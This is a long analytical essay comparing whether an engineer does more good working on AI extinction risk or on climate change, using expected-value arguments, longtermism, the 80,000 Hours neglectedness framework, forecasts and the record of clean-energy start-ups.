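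Cutoffs also have problems. A 1% risk over a century is about 1 in 10,000 a year, so someone who applied Buffon's rule year by year could ignore a danger they would take seriously over a lifetime. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2024) describes a deeper difficulty. Suppose you can save a million people for certain, and someone keeps offering to double the number in exchange for a 1% cut in your chance of success. Each trade looks sensible, but after 700 of them your chance of saving anyone is below 1 in 1,000. You can accept this result, refuse at some point to double the number of lives for a very small extra risk, or say that each trade is an improvement but the final position is worse than the first. All three are uncomfortable, so the odd results of expected value aren't enough to reject it.

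The objection is stronger when it concerns one person's contribution. Suppose an engineer has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing extinction. In expectation she saves 82 lives, but she will almost certainly save nobody. Climate work is different because each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming. An engineer who prevents a million tonnes of emissions has very probably done some good, even though no one can identify the people she helped.

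Hilary Greaves and colleagues argue in *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2024) that people who want to be sure of making a difference themselves can leave everyone worse off. Suppose 10,000 engineers can each either save ten people for certain or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 20,000. Each engineer who gambles will probably save no one. But if all of them gamble and their chances are independent, they will save 200,000 people on average, compared with 100,000 if they all choose the safe option, and there is roughly a 93% chance that they will save more than 100,000.

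Adding people protects against one person's bad luck when their projects are independent, but AI safety projects mostly aren't. If the argument that people could lose control of AI is wrong, everyone working on that problem fails at once, however many of them there are.

### What if nobody knows the probability?

Some people who would act on a known 1% risk object to acting on a 1% figure that somebody made up. The Los Angeles Times reports that Michael Vermeer, who studies emerging technologies at RAND, said predictions of extinction by AI are "better understood as prophecies" because they all depend on critical assumptions that nobody can test.

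In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that a dislike of unknown probabilities is common and doesn't fit ordinary expected value. In his example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black can explain both choices, because the first implies that black is less than one-third likely and the second implies that it is more than one-third likely.

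People who dislike unknown probabilities can use a range instead of a single number and choose the option that does best under the least favourable number in it. This seems to favour climate work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of extinction is between 0.1% and 10%. An AI project would remove a hundredth of that risk, and a climate project of the same cost would save 500,000 people. The AI project would save between 82,000 and 8.2 million people in expectation, so the climate project is better at the bottom of the range.

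But that test measures only what the project achieves. A person could equally ask which choice leaves the world in the best state if things are as bad as they might be. The worst case is then a 10% chance of extinction, or 820 million expected deaths, of which the AI project prevents 8.2 million, while the climate project still prevents only 500,000 deaths. Whether caution favours climate or AI therefore depends on whether the person is more afraid of wasting her effort or of leaving the worst danger alone.

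People who care more about the outcome than about their own record should probably use the second test, as most people do when they buy insurance. They don't know the chance of a house fire precisely, but they would rather waste the premium than lose the house. Chatonsky (2026) takes a similar attitude in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*. He writes that humanity has identified two civilisation-scale risks and is barely taking AI seriously, which he calls an ethical problem as well as a political one. The comparison with insurance is imperfect, because insurance pays out after a fire, while nobody can be sure that AI safety research would help in a catastrophe.

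### Do future generations count?

The calculations so far include only people who die, but extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived afterwards. Longtermism is the view that our actions' effects on the distant future matter a great deal. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the best-known argument for a strong version of it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future.

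"The Case for Strong Longtermism" bases its argument on how many people could live in the future. The lowest of its three estimates is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion, and its main estimate is 10²⁴, which allows for space settlement and digital minds. The paper then assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, and that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending would remove a hundredth of that risk. Even on the lowest population estimate, each $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives. Nobody knows whether a billion dollars would reduce the risk that much, but the estimated future population is so large that the spending could be far less effective and still look like an excellent use of money.

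Let N be the number of future people whom extinction would prevent. Climate change could also cause extinction indirectly, so let its probability be c and that of extinction by AI be a. AI then has the larger expected loss if

(a − c) × (8.2 billion + N) > D

With D at 83 million, a has to exceed c by about 1 percentage point if N is zero, but by less than one in a million if N is 10¹⁴. At that size of N, the climate deaths hardly affect the ranking, which depends on which problem is more likely to end humanity. *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* quotes Halstead's best guess of about 1 in 100,000 for the indirect risk from warming. On that estimate, AI comes first unless its risk is also very small. Once N is this large, increasing it further doesn't change the ranking, because N multiplies both risks.

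The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the huge value of N. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he points out that saving humanity this century achieves much less if something else is likely to destroy it in the next. Suppose the chance of extinction is r in every century. People who survive this one can then expect

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

further centuries. With Ord's total risk of 1 in 6, that is only five. If about 12 billion people are born in each century, N is 60 billion, more than a thousand times smaller than Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate.

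In Thorstad's model, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the world is very dangerous or fairly safe. If the risk is r and people remove a fraction f of it, the chance of survival rises by f × r. Survival is worth 1/r centuries, counting this one, so the gain is f centuries, whatever r is. Greater danger also shortens the future that safety work would save, so in this model it does not make the work more valuable, though people who are alarmed about extinction tend to assume that it does.

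If N is 60 billion, the break-even gap between a and c for 83 million climate deaths is about 0.12 percentage points. That is far above one in a million but well below 1 percentage point, so Thorstad's objection weakens the case from future generations but does not remove it.

The future could be much longer if the risk fell sharply and stayed low. AI might be the best example of such a risk, because the danger would be greatest when somebody first builds a system more capable than people. If that goes well, the danger may not return every century. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting lasting safety. Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but perhaps not from a hostile AI, and people may invent new dangers, as they have in the past hundred years. Whether the risk would stay low affects the value of N more than any detail of the arithmetic.

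Other people think N should be zero because, although it is terrible for people to die, preventing someone from existing harms nobody. This makes climate change look worse by comparison, because its victims in 2200 will exist and suffer, and Bressler's totals, which stop in 2100, leave them out. However, the philosopher Derek Parfit noticed a problem with this reasoning in the 1980s. A large change in energy policy alters how people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, almost none of the people alive would have existed under the other policy, so it is hard to say that the policy made any of them worse off. Anyone who wants to protect people living in a hotter world in 2200 therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on harm to particular individuals, and many such reasons also count against extinction.

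### How soon might advanced AI arrive?

In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman finds METR's chart of AI progress scarier than the carbon dioxide chart Al Gore made famous, because the AI line goes "off the charts" in about five years instead of fifty. METR's chart shows the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It doesn't measure danger, and METR has called values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Bregman is right that AI is moving faster than the climate, but we can't use the chart to predict when AI will become uncontrollable.

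Forecasts of when general AI will arrive vary widely. In July 2026, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. To qualify, a system must be able to pass as human in a long interrogation and assemble a model car with robotic arms. An earlier version of the forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival before 2028 and a 25% chance of arrival after 2045.

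The worst climate disasters, such as the melting of an ice sheet, would mostly take decades or more. One of the most dangerous possibilities, which scientists call termination shock, would also need a long build-up. A desperate government could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, as volcanoes do. If people kept emitting carbon dioxide for thirty years while the particles masked the warming, and a war then stopped the spraying, decades of warming would arrive within a few years. Stopping after two years would do much less damage, because little warming would have built up.

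A climate catastrophe could also come soon. Prengaman (2026), in *A climate novel imagined a heat wave killing 20 million people*, reports scientists' warnings that such an event is no longer just fiction, and that the next climate catastrophe could come in 50 years "or much sooner". A very hot and humid week combined with a power failure could kill enormous numbers of people in the 2030s. So the timing of AI risk makes it more urgent on average, but not in every case.

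*Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks*, a preprint addressed to climate scientists, asks how fast progress in AI would affect the relative value of near-term and long-term research. It sets out three broad scenarios for AI and recommends no single response, but suggests that climate researchers might reconsider how they train graduate students and work with people in AI safety.

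Long-range climate research could lose value if AI caused a catastrophe before anyone used the results, or if AI could do the same research much faster. The loss can be roughly estimated from the earlier Metaculus forecast, which gave a 75% chance that general AI would exist by 2045. A project due to deliver its benefits that year would keep about 63% of its value on average if the arrival of general AI halved that value, and 25% if it eliminated it. For a project due to deliver its benefits in 2032, with a 50% chance that general AI would arrive first, the figures would be 75% and 50%.

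A loss of this size matters when choosing between two climate projects, but much less when choosing between climate and AI, because people's estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Climate work keeps its full value if advanced AI comes late, if governments slow its development, or if it proves less useful than its makers hope.

Climate work with quick benefits is safer from this problem. A solar farm cuts emissions on its first day, but most of the deaths it prevents through lower warming would have come late in the century. If it replaces a coal plant, though, people nearby breathe cleaner air at once. Adaptation also brings early benefits. Someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2035 still has good reasons to build cooling centres or clean up a city's air.

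AI safety work has a timing problem too. A student who begins a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031, and almost half the probability in the Metaculus forecast falls before then. If the most worried people are right about the date, she will finish too late to use most of what she has learned. Short timelines favour people who already have useful skills, and a newcomer may have a better chance of contributing if the date is later than the worried people expect.

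Friedman rejects the idea that advanced AI would make climate work unnecessary. He imagines people spending $15 trillion on a superintelligence that, when asked for help, tells them to decarbonise the world economy at once. They have had the plan since the early 2020s, he writes, and lack the will rather than the information. His argument is convincing for power stations and cars, but less so for cement and aviation, where doing without fossil fuels is still expensive. Better technology can also change what people are willing to do, as cheap solar panels did.

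### Is it better to start with a problem whose remedy is known?

Geoffrey Hinton's point that the world knows how to stop warming, but not what to do about AI, seems to support Stokes's argument. Climate policy has also helped lower projections of warming, while no comparable measurement shows that AI safety research has made extinction less likely. For a person who wants to be confident that her work will help someone, these are stronger reasons to work on climate than the fact that people are already dying.

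But Hinton compared two different kinds of remedy. "Stop burning carbon" describes what people should stop doing, but not how to persuade them. "Stop building more powerful AI" is just as easy to say, and companies and governments have strong reasons to ignore both.

Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, suspects that climate change and AI safety are both now mainly policy problems, held up more by a lack of political will than by a lack of technical solutions. She quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who five years ago thought that controlling AI would need a fundamental insight but now thinks researchers know many of the measures that would help. He is optimistic about reducing the danger from systems companies might soon build, but that doesn't show that anyone could control a system far more capable than people.

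Climate work still has one large advantage, because engineers have a substitute for much of what causes the harm. A household that switches from coal to solar power still gets electricity, whereas a country that gives up advanced AI loses whatever cures and wealth it might have brought, and its rivals may not give it up. More limited AI systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, could provide some of the same benefits with much less danger, but nobody knows yet how much of the demand for advanced AI they could meet.

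## Where does one more person make the larger difference?

One more person usually does more good on AI risk than on climate change by the calculations career advisers use, because far fewer people already work on AI risk. The calculated advantage can be a factor of a thousand or more. It is much smaller if most of the climate workforce is doing jobs that would exist anyway, and it disappears if AI safety work achieves almost nothing.

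### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Nobody can directly measure how much good one more person would do on either problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* therefore splits the quantity into three ratios, using a method that began at Coefficient Giving, a large American funder of charities and research:

good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person)

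Multiplying three ratios gives the good done per extra person, because the percentages in them cancel. The first ratio is scale, or how much better the world would be without the problem. The second is tractability, which 80,000 Hours defined in 2017 as the share of a problem that would be solved by doubling the resources spent on it. The third is neglectedness, or the percentage that one more person adds to the field. That is 1% in a field of a hundred people but only 0.0001% in a field of a million.

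Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives an example from global health. In the 2000s, wider vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Large organisations have since paid for most of those vaccines, and the cheapest way for a donor to save a life now costs around $3,000.

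The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that in fields with many different problems, each doubling of resources tends to produce the same amount of progress. He calls this the law of logarithmic returns. For instance, spending on drug research grew exponentially while the United States kept approving new drugs at a roughly steady rate. He expects the rule to fail at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher, and at the end, when they may be lower.

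The rule gives a simple formula for a newcomer. Let V be the value of solving the whole problem, t the share of it that a doubling would solve, and n the number of people already at work. When one person joins, the workforce grows from n to n + 1, so she does an amount of good equal to

V × t × log₂((n + 1)/n) ≈ 1.44 × V × t / n

if n is large. Her contribution is proportional to scale times tractability, divided by the number of people already there.

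### What the formula gives

80,000 Hours estimated in March 2026 that fewer than 10,000 people were working to reduce AI risk. There is no comparable count for climate change. The International Renewable Energy Agency counted 16.2 million renewable energy jobs in 2023, or about 1,600 for every person working on AI risk, and its count excludes jobs in electric cars and insulation.

The rough totals of expected deaths given earlier are 24 million from warming by 2100 on today's path and, if the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction is right, 30 million from AI. If doubling either workforce solved a tenth of its problem, one more person working on AI risk would save about 430 lives in expectation, compared with about 0.2 for one more person working on climate change.

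Neither figure is a prediction, and the second shows a weakness in the method. On Bressler's estimates, 0.2 lives corresponds to between 1,000 and 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a career. A competent engineer could easily prevent more than that if her project would not have gone ahead without her. The formula gives a low number because it treats all 16.2 million people as interchangeable, whether they install panels or design a better battery.

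The ratio between the two results is more useful than either result alone. Warming causes 24 million deaths in every row of the table, while the other figures vary. The rows with ten climate workers per AI worker use an invented count of 100,000 climate workers, meant to include only those who cut emissions faster than ordinary business would.

| Expected deaths from AI | How much more tractable climate change is | Climate workers per AI risk worker | Where one more person does more good |
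|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million (0.38% chance of extinction) | The same | 1,600 | AI, by 2,000 times |
| 30 million | 100 times | 1,600 | AI, by 20 times |
| 30 million | 100 times | 10 | Climate, by 8 times |
| 820 million (10% chance) | 100 times | 10 | AI, by 3.4 times |
| 82,000 (0.001% chance) | The same | 1,600 | AI, by 5.5 times |
| 82,000 | 10 times | 1,600 | Climate, by 1.8 times |

The first row would favor climate change over AI risk if, with the other estimates unchanged, the chance of extinction were below about 1 in 550,000 or climate change were 2,000 times as tractable as AI risk.

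*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* explains why a gap that large would be surprising. If doubling the resources solves 10% of a typical problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% progress. Few soluble problems are that hard. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would be solved by a single doubling, and people seldom leave such easy problems unsolved. The post makes an exception for problems that nobody knows how to approach, such as teleportation.

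AI risk might be one of the exceptions. A reader's comment under the post reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, saw no promising way to tackle the core of the problem. Another cites Luke Muehlhauser, who has made grants in AI governance, as saying that almost all the projects he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. If the harm and the good were also of similar size, t would be close to zero, and a shortage of workers would be no reason to join such projects. Other researchers, such as Buck Shlegeris, think they already know of many measures that would help. This disagreement affects the result more than the exact number of workers.

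### How 80,000 Hours ranks the two

80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* states that the organisation has ranked risks from AI first since 2016. EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that, in the scores published that year, AI was more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, the lowest-rated area. 80,000 Hours does not take these ratios literally. Its scores sometimes make one problem 10,000 times as good to work on as another, and it suspects that gaps that large partly reflect scoring errors.

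80,000 Hours listed climate change among the most pressing problems until October 2024, when its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* moved it to a lower category, "other pressing problems", beside global health. The main reason was that an estimate of global climate finance had risen from $640 billion a year in 2019/20 to $1.265 trillion. 80,000 Hours also argued that past efforts had made warming of more than 4°C less likely, and that warming was much less likely than AI, pandemics or nuclear war to cause extinction. It accepted that climate change was probably more tractable than some of the problems ranked above it, but not by enough to outweigh these other considerations.

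In April 2025 the organisation decided to concentrate on advanced AI, and that June it merged its categories into one list. Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted the list in January. The nine entries were, in order, power-seeking AI, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics, emerging challenges, great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health, and climate change. Climate change was still last in March.

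80,000 Hours ranks climate change ninth, though it considers even the bottom entries on its list far more pressing than most of the problems people work on. The ranking is weak evidence because the organisation no longer investigates problems unrelated to AI, so climate change's position depends on old research. The organisation also relies mainly on advisers who work on effective altruism, AI and existential risk, so its ranking can't serve as an independent check on the people who already put AI first. 80,000 Hours calls its focus on AI a significant bet, and says that progress in AI might stall or the danger might be smaller than it thinks.

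80,000 Hours says its ranking of problems depends most on assuming that very capable AI could come soon and change everything, that existential risks and future generations deserve great weight, and that people should work on problems even when they are unsure what would help. Without these assumptions, it says, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would rank higher. If animals didn't count either, global health might come first. Climate change doesn't come first in any of these cases, so an engineer who rejects the argument about AI still needs a reason to prefer climate work to fighting malaria.

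Climate finance has grown since the 2024 ranking. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts it at about $1.6 trillion a year. The Climate Policy Initiative, whose estimates 80,000 Hours uses, has published early figures for 2024 above $2 trillion. The growth may not last. 80,000 Hours warned in October 2024 that American support could fall if Donald Trump won the election. He won, and in July 2025 Congress cut many clean energy tax credits.

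The AI risk field is growing too, from a very low base. 80,000 Hours thinks only about 1,000 people work on alignment (giving AI systems the right goals) and control (keeping people able to stop them), and fewer than 10,000 on a wider range of AI risks. Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Funding could grow faster than staff. OpenAI's non-profit foundation announced in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to both health and resilience to AI, but gave no timetable.

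If the AI safety workforce kept growing at McAleese's rate of about 40% a year, it would reach roughly 32,000 by 2035. By the formula, someone who joined then would contribute about a thirtieth as much as someone who joined in 2025. But even if renewable energy's own workforce stopped growing, it would still be 500 times as large as AI safety's. The growth of AI safety is therefore a good reason to join the field early, but only a modest reason to choose climate change instead.

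### Is climate change really so crowded?

Most climate finance is ordinary commercial investment. If a power company spends $1 billion on a solar farm instead of $1 billion on a gas plant, the whole sum counts as climate finance, although the company has spent nothing extra. The organisation's original climate profile, from 2016, estimated spending at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, then cut that to an effective $10–100 billion, partly because much of it would have happened anyway.

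The answer can change greatly depending on which money is counted. In October 2024 80,000 Hours wrote that climate change received about ten times as much money as work against pandemics and other biological threats. The figures in its newer career guide imply a ratio of at least 160, and its March 2026 list gives a ratio of 500 for engineered pandemics. If only philanthropic money is counted, the guide's figures are $6–10 billion for climate change and $1 billion for pandemic prevention, so the ratio falls to between six and ten. A person joining a climate charity should probably use the philanthropic ratio, because her choices are more like a donor's than an energy company's.

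The 80,000 Hours framework usually accounts for commercial work by counting only direct effort and then lowering the tractability score, since businesses will already have tried many of the promising ideas. The same correction should apply to AI. Companies pay engineers to make their models reliable because customers want reliable products, and some of that work also makes the models easier to control. It would be unfair to count every solar installer as working on climate change without counting those engineers as working on AI risk.

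Another caveat in the framework is that a narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one. Fighting malaria looks more promising than improving global health because malaria is one of the best parts of global health to work on. Climate change is very broad and alignment is narrow, so it would be fairer to compare alignment with low-carbon cement, or with protecting farm workers from heat. Some parts of the climate problem receive relatively little money. Adaptation got about $63 billion of the $1.265 trillion, or 5%. Johannes Ackva, who advises donors on climate grants at Founders Pledge, has long urged them to support less fashionable work, such as advanced nuclear power and cleaner heavy industry.

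*Against neglectedness* gives another reason to look for gaps in crowded fields, which can still leave their best work undone. It counts 76 animal charities in Britain and finds only four that seem to focus on factory farming, which most people in effective altruism consider the largest animal problem by far. Sometimes, though, a gap exists because it is hard to fill. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* studied adaptation to extreme heat for a prize competition and concluded that donors could not support it, because no organisation seemed to be doing the work. An engineer willing to start such an organisation could find an opportunity there.

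### Should neglect mean falling short of what is needed?

Some critics of the framework say that a problem is neglected if it receives less than it needs, even if it already receives a lot. The IPCC has called for three to six times as much climate funding as the world now provides. On this view, staying away from climate work because many people already do it is like refusing to join an army in wartime because it already has soldiers.

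This shortfall already raises climate change's score in the formula somewhat, through tractability. If tripling the resources would solve the problem completely, each doubling would solve 63% of it, because tripling is about 1.6 doublings. If the world needed six times the resources, each doubling would solve 39%. These figures are about six and four times the 10% assumed for a typical problem. They are also generous, because meeting the IPCC's goals would still leave a good deal of warming, and money isn't the only thing missing. A factor of four to six is far too small to offset a headcount ratio of 1,600, though it would offset much of a ratio of ten.

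The comparison with an army is right for a country deciding how many soldiers to recruit. But a volunteer who could join either the infantry or a six-person code-breaking unit faces a different choice, and the size of the infantry matters to it. 80,000 Hours agrees that climate change should get more money and people. It claims only that many people starting a career can do even more good elsewhere.

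### Do returns always diminish?

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a back garden. The tenth truckload costs about as much to remove as the first, so what other people have already spent doesn't matter. Some climate work is like this. If a tenth solar farm replaces as much coal power as the ninth did, we can judge it by the cost of each tonne of emissions it prevents, however many solar farms already exist.

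In some cases, earlier effort makes later effort more effective. German subsidies helped to cut the cost of solar modules by 92% between 2000 and 2020, so a dollar bought about twelve times as many modules by the end of that period. This is a strong argument for spending money on solar power, but a less clear one for working in it. Once solar farms are profitable, companies will usually hire someone to build them, so a person who takes one of those jobs may add little beyond what the next-best candidate would have done.

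AI safety raises the opposite difficulty. *Against neglectedness* points out that work on some problems achieves almost nothing until the last piece is in place, and suggests that safe AI may be one of them. A method for controlling a superintelligent system might be useless when it is only nine-tenths complete. In that case, early workers would not take the easy successes and leave the hard ones for later, because nobody would succeed until the method was finished.

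The formula can still hold on average. Suppose researchers don't know how much work such a problem needs, and think each doubling of effort is equally likely to be the one that solves it. Every doubling then adds the same amount to the chance of success, which is what logarithmic returns mean. But this assumption is only for cases where people know little, and particular facts can overturn it. In early 2020, doubling the world's spending on COVID vaccines from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since no one can vaccinate billions of people for $2 million. Anyone who thinks controlling AI will need a vast programme has reason to worry that a neglected field is too small to succeed at all.

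### Does it matter that climate progress is easier to measure?

People working on climate change can measure their progress by tracking emissions. 80,000 Hours treats this as a reason to think the problem is more tractable, because it helps people see which methods work and copy them. Britain's emissions per person have fallen by a third since 2007, as the country used energy more efficiently and replaced coal first with gas and then with renewable power. Several countries cleaned up their electricity in the 1970s and 1980s by building nuclear plants quickly.

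AI safety has no common measure of results comparable to tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided, and funders who can't tell good projects from bad ones will keep paying for both.

But if one workforce is 1,600 times the size of the other, easier measurement is likely to reverse the answer only when the chance of extinction is very small, as in the last row of the table above.

### Will the climate's future be settled before a newcomer is useful?

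Ackva, who works on climate change, has given another reason for young people to avoid working on it. He told 80,000 Hours that climate policies, technologies and emissions could be essentially "locked in" within about 10 to 15 years. Most people have their greatest impact after at least a decade in a field, so someone starting now might become really good at climate work just after the big decisions have been made.

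The interview took place in 2023, so his window closes between 2033 and 2038. A student who graduates in 2027 and needs ten years to become an expert will be ready in 2037, near the end of that window or after it. His argument is plausible because power stations and steelworks last for decades and new technologies take years to become cheap. A country that builds a coal plant in 2030 will probably want to run it until the 2060s.

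But people will still be emitting carbon dioxide in 2040 on any realistic path, and every tonne they avoid will still reduce warming. Governments can also reverse their climate policies, as the United States has done repeatedly. Demand for adaptation should rise as the planet gets hotter, so an engineer who learns to protect cities from floods will probably be more useful in 2045 than today. Ackva's argument applies best to young people who hope to influence which energy technologies become widely used.

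It also doesn't clearly favour AI, where short timelines disadvantage newcomers just as much. If general AI arrived in October 2032, the Metaculus median, the same student would have only five years of experience. An experienced power engineer can contribute to climate work immediately, so for her a shortage of time is a reason to stay where she is.

### Bill Gates and the best use of climate money

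On 28 October 2025, shortly before the UN climate conference in Brazil, Bill Gates published a memo called *Three tough truths about climate*. He wrote that climate change is serious but "will not lead to humanity's demise", that temperature is not the best measure of progress, and that health and prosperity are the best defence against a hotter climate. He wanted governments and donors to judge spending by how much it improves people's lives, especially in the poorest countries. He cited researchers at the University of Chicago who found that accounting for expected economic growth cuts projected deaths from climate change by more than half.

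Gates still supported clean energy, and he called for more investment to make clean steel, cement and jet fuel as cheap as the dirty versions. But he complained that short-term emissions targets were drawing money away from things that would help people more. He told reporters that he would accept an extra 0.1°C of warming to get rid of malaria.

The evidence on deaths supports that exchange. Linear interpolation between Bressler's two totals gives about 4.4 million deaths by 2100 from 0.1°C of warming. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, or 45 million over 75 years at that rate. The comparison slightly overstates Gates's case, because malaria deaths would probably fall anyway and Bressler leaves out several ways in which warming kills. But the difference is tenfold, so the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were well off.

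Many climate scientists objected that nobody faces such a trade-off. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton said that Gates had presented a false choice between cutting emissions and helping the poor, and that opponents of climate action would misuse his words. Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania said that there is no greater threat to developing countries than the climate crisis. Katharine Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist in Texas, argued that climate change is "the hole in every bucket", including those for poverty and disease, rather than a separate bucket. Kristie Ebi, who studies climate and health at the University of Washington, agreed that the UN talks should focus on human well-being, but thought Gates had assumed that the rest of the world would stay the same. Oppenheimer's warning proved correct within days, when Trump claimed that Gates had admitted being completely wrong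 about climate change, which Gates called a gigantic misreading.

Hayhoe is right that warming makes hunger and disease worse, so a comparison that leaves out those effects will undervalue climate work. But her point doesn't show that cutting emissions is the best way to help someone at risk of malaria, and a donor with $3,000 has to choose. Oppenheimer's objection applies more to a government, which can pay for both vaccines and power lines, than to one engineer choosing what to work on for the next ten years. The memo did not compare climate change with AI risk, but it supports 80,000 Hours' ranking of global health above climate change. It also gives an engineer who stays in climate work a reason to choose cement, steel or aviation.

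## What can engineers do about each problem?

Many engineers already have skills that would be useful on either problem. Most of the fall in the cost of clean power since 2010 came from mass-producing ordinary solar panels and batteries. Much of the technical work on AI risk is testing, security and other work that software companies already do. An engineer's existing skills can outweigh a moderate difference in importance between the two problems, but usually not an enormous one.

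### Victor's programme for climate work

Victor published his survey of technical climate work in November 2015. He left policy aside because, in his view, engineers create options for policymakers. He looked for useful jobs at each stage of the energy system.

He thought solar cells and wind turbines were already good enough and that the remaining cost was in everything around them. Panels were only 25% of the cost of a solar power system, so he recommended working on racks, inverters, installation and software. For example, researchers at MIT had improved estimates of how much wind a site would get, which helped developers decide where to build.

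Grid operators have to match supply with demand at every moment, which gets harder as more power comes from sun and wind. Victor wanted algorithms that would route power among millions of small devices, much as the internet routes data. These could, for example, keep neighbours' water heaters from running at the same time. He called energy storage perhaps the most critical technical problem. All the batteries on Earth could hold less than ten minutes of the world's energy use, and at the growth rates people then expected, it would take eighty years to build enough.

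His best example of saving energy was the work of the physicist Art Rosenfeld, who helped stop the growth of electricity use per person in California. Half of the savings came from letting utilities profit when they sold less power, and half from efficiency standards. In 1975 state officials proposed a standard limiting windows to 15% of wall area because their computer program showed that windows wasted energy. They had set the indoor temperature in the program to 72°F all year, so it didn't count the benefit of winter sun coming through the windows. Rosenfeld decided that California needed better programs, and their descendants still inform building standards.

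Victor also wanted better tools for scientists and readers. He recommended working on Julia, a programming language for technical computing, and he wanted policy articles to include models that readers could adjust. His example was the American "cash for clunkers" scheme of 2009, which paid people to replace inefficient cars. In his sample proposal, readers could change the budget, the rebate or the mileage limits and see how much fuel the scheme would save and its cost per tonne of avoided emissions. People who disagreed about the scheme could then see which assumption they disagreed about.

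### Which of his bets paid?

None of the four hardware start-ups that Victor cited as examples succeeded with the product he described. Makani put wind turbines on a tethered wing that flew in circles. Anderson reports in *Airborne Wind Energy Company Closes Shop, Opens Patents* that its floating version needed 70 tons of material per megawatt, compared with 800 or more for ordinary floating turbines. But the wing flew too slowly in strong winds and often too fast in weak ones, so it produced less power than its designers had planned. Meanwhile, wind and solar power became much cheaper. Echeverri (2020) writes in *Sharing Makani with the world* that the company could not find the investment it needed and closed after 13 years. It gave away its code, flight logs and reports for others to use.

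Altaeros gave up on its blimp-lifted turbine in December 2015, a month after Victor's essay appeared. The company switched to balloons that carry mobile phone equipment and later won a $99 million contract for border surveillance, as Lobner (2024) describes in *Altaeros Energies*. Co-founder Ben Glass said a collapse in oil prices had removed much of the turbine's advantage, according to Engel (2017), in *SoftBank-Backed Altaeros Wants Blimps to Deliver "SaaS in the Sky"*.

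Sunfolding tilted solar panels with compressed air in plastic bags, a design that needed three or four structural parts instead of dozens. Latitude Media's *A pandemic, an earthquake, and the end of Sunfolding* gives the founder's account of why the company failed. A field test in 2015 showed that it had to redesign the whole product, and it then spent five years trying to keep up with the falling price of solar power. In 2020 it stopped work for six months to improve its manufacturing, but the pandemic stretched the pause to nearly two years. An earthquake in Turkey then cut off its supply of an essential plastic, and it ran out of money in 2023.

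LightSail raised $80 million to store energy as compressed air, and it failed too. In Entrevestor's *Innovacorp Loses $2M on LightSail*, a LightSail investor says that lithium-ion batteries had progressed more. In *Long overdue updates RE*, co-founder Fong instead blames the main investors for turning the company into a business that licensed tanks. She also notes that Hydrostor, a rival compressed-air firm, later raised $250 million. Her account is a reason not to dismiss compressed air, though raising money doesn't show that Hydrostor can compete with batteries.

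Meanwhile, the ordinary products became very cheap. The average lithium-ion battery pack cost $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, down from $1,474 in 2010, according to McKerracher's *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*. The cost of solar electricity fell by 89% over the same period, to $44 per megawatt-hour, according to Zawya's *$480bln fossil-fuel costs avoided by renewable energy boom in 2025*. In very sunny places, solar power with enough batteries to run around the clock costs $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour, compared with $70 to $85 for new coal power in China and more than $100 for new gas, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). "Around the clock" slightly overstates the reliability, since Business Standard's *India among lowest-cost solar markets, beats China on PV power cost* gives a similar cost for systems that are 95% reliable.

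The start-ups were competing with products that kept getting cheaper. Battery packs, for example, became about 16% cheaper every year on average between 2010 and 2025. If an engineer starts designing a storage system that will cost half as much as the batteries on sale that day, and batteries keep getting cheaper at that rate, her design will have no price advantage left after four years, and LightSail, Makani and Sunfolding all took longer than that.

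Battery and solar manufacturers cut prices by building very large factories, competing fiercely and making many small improvements. Chinese firms also built far more capacity than they needed, so some of today's prices leave little profit and could rise again. McKerracher accepts that profit margins shrank but says innovation and efficiency also lowered prices.

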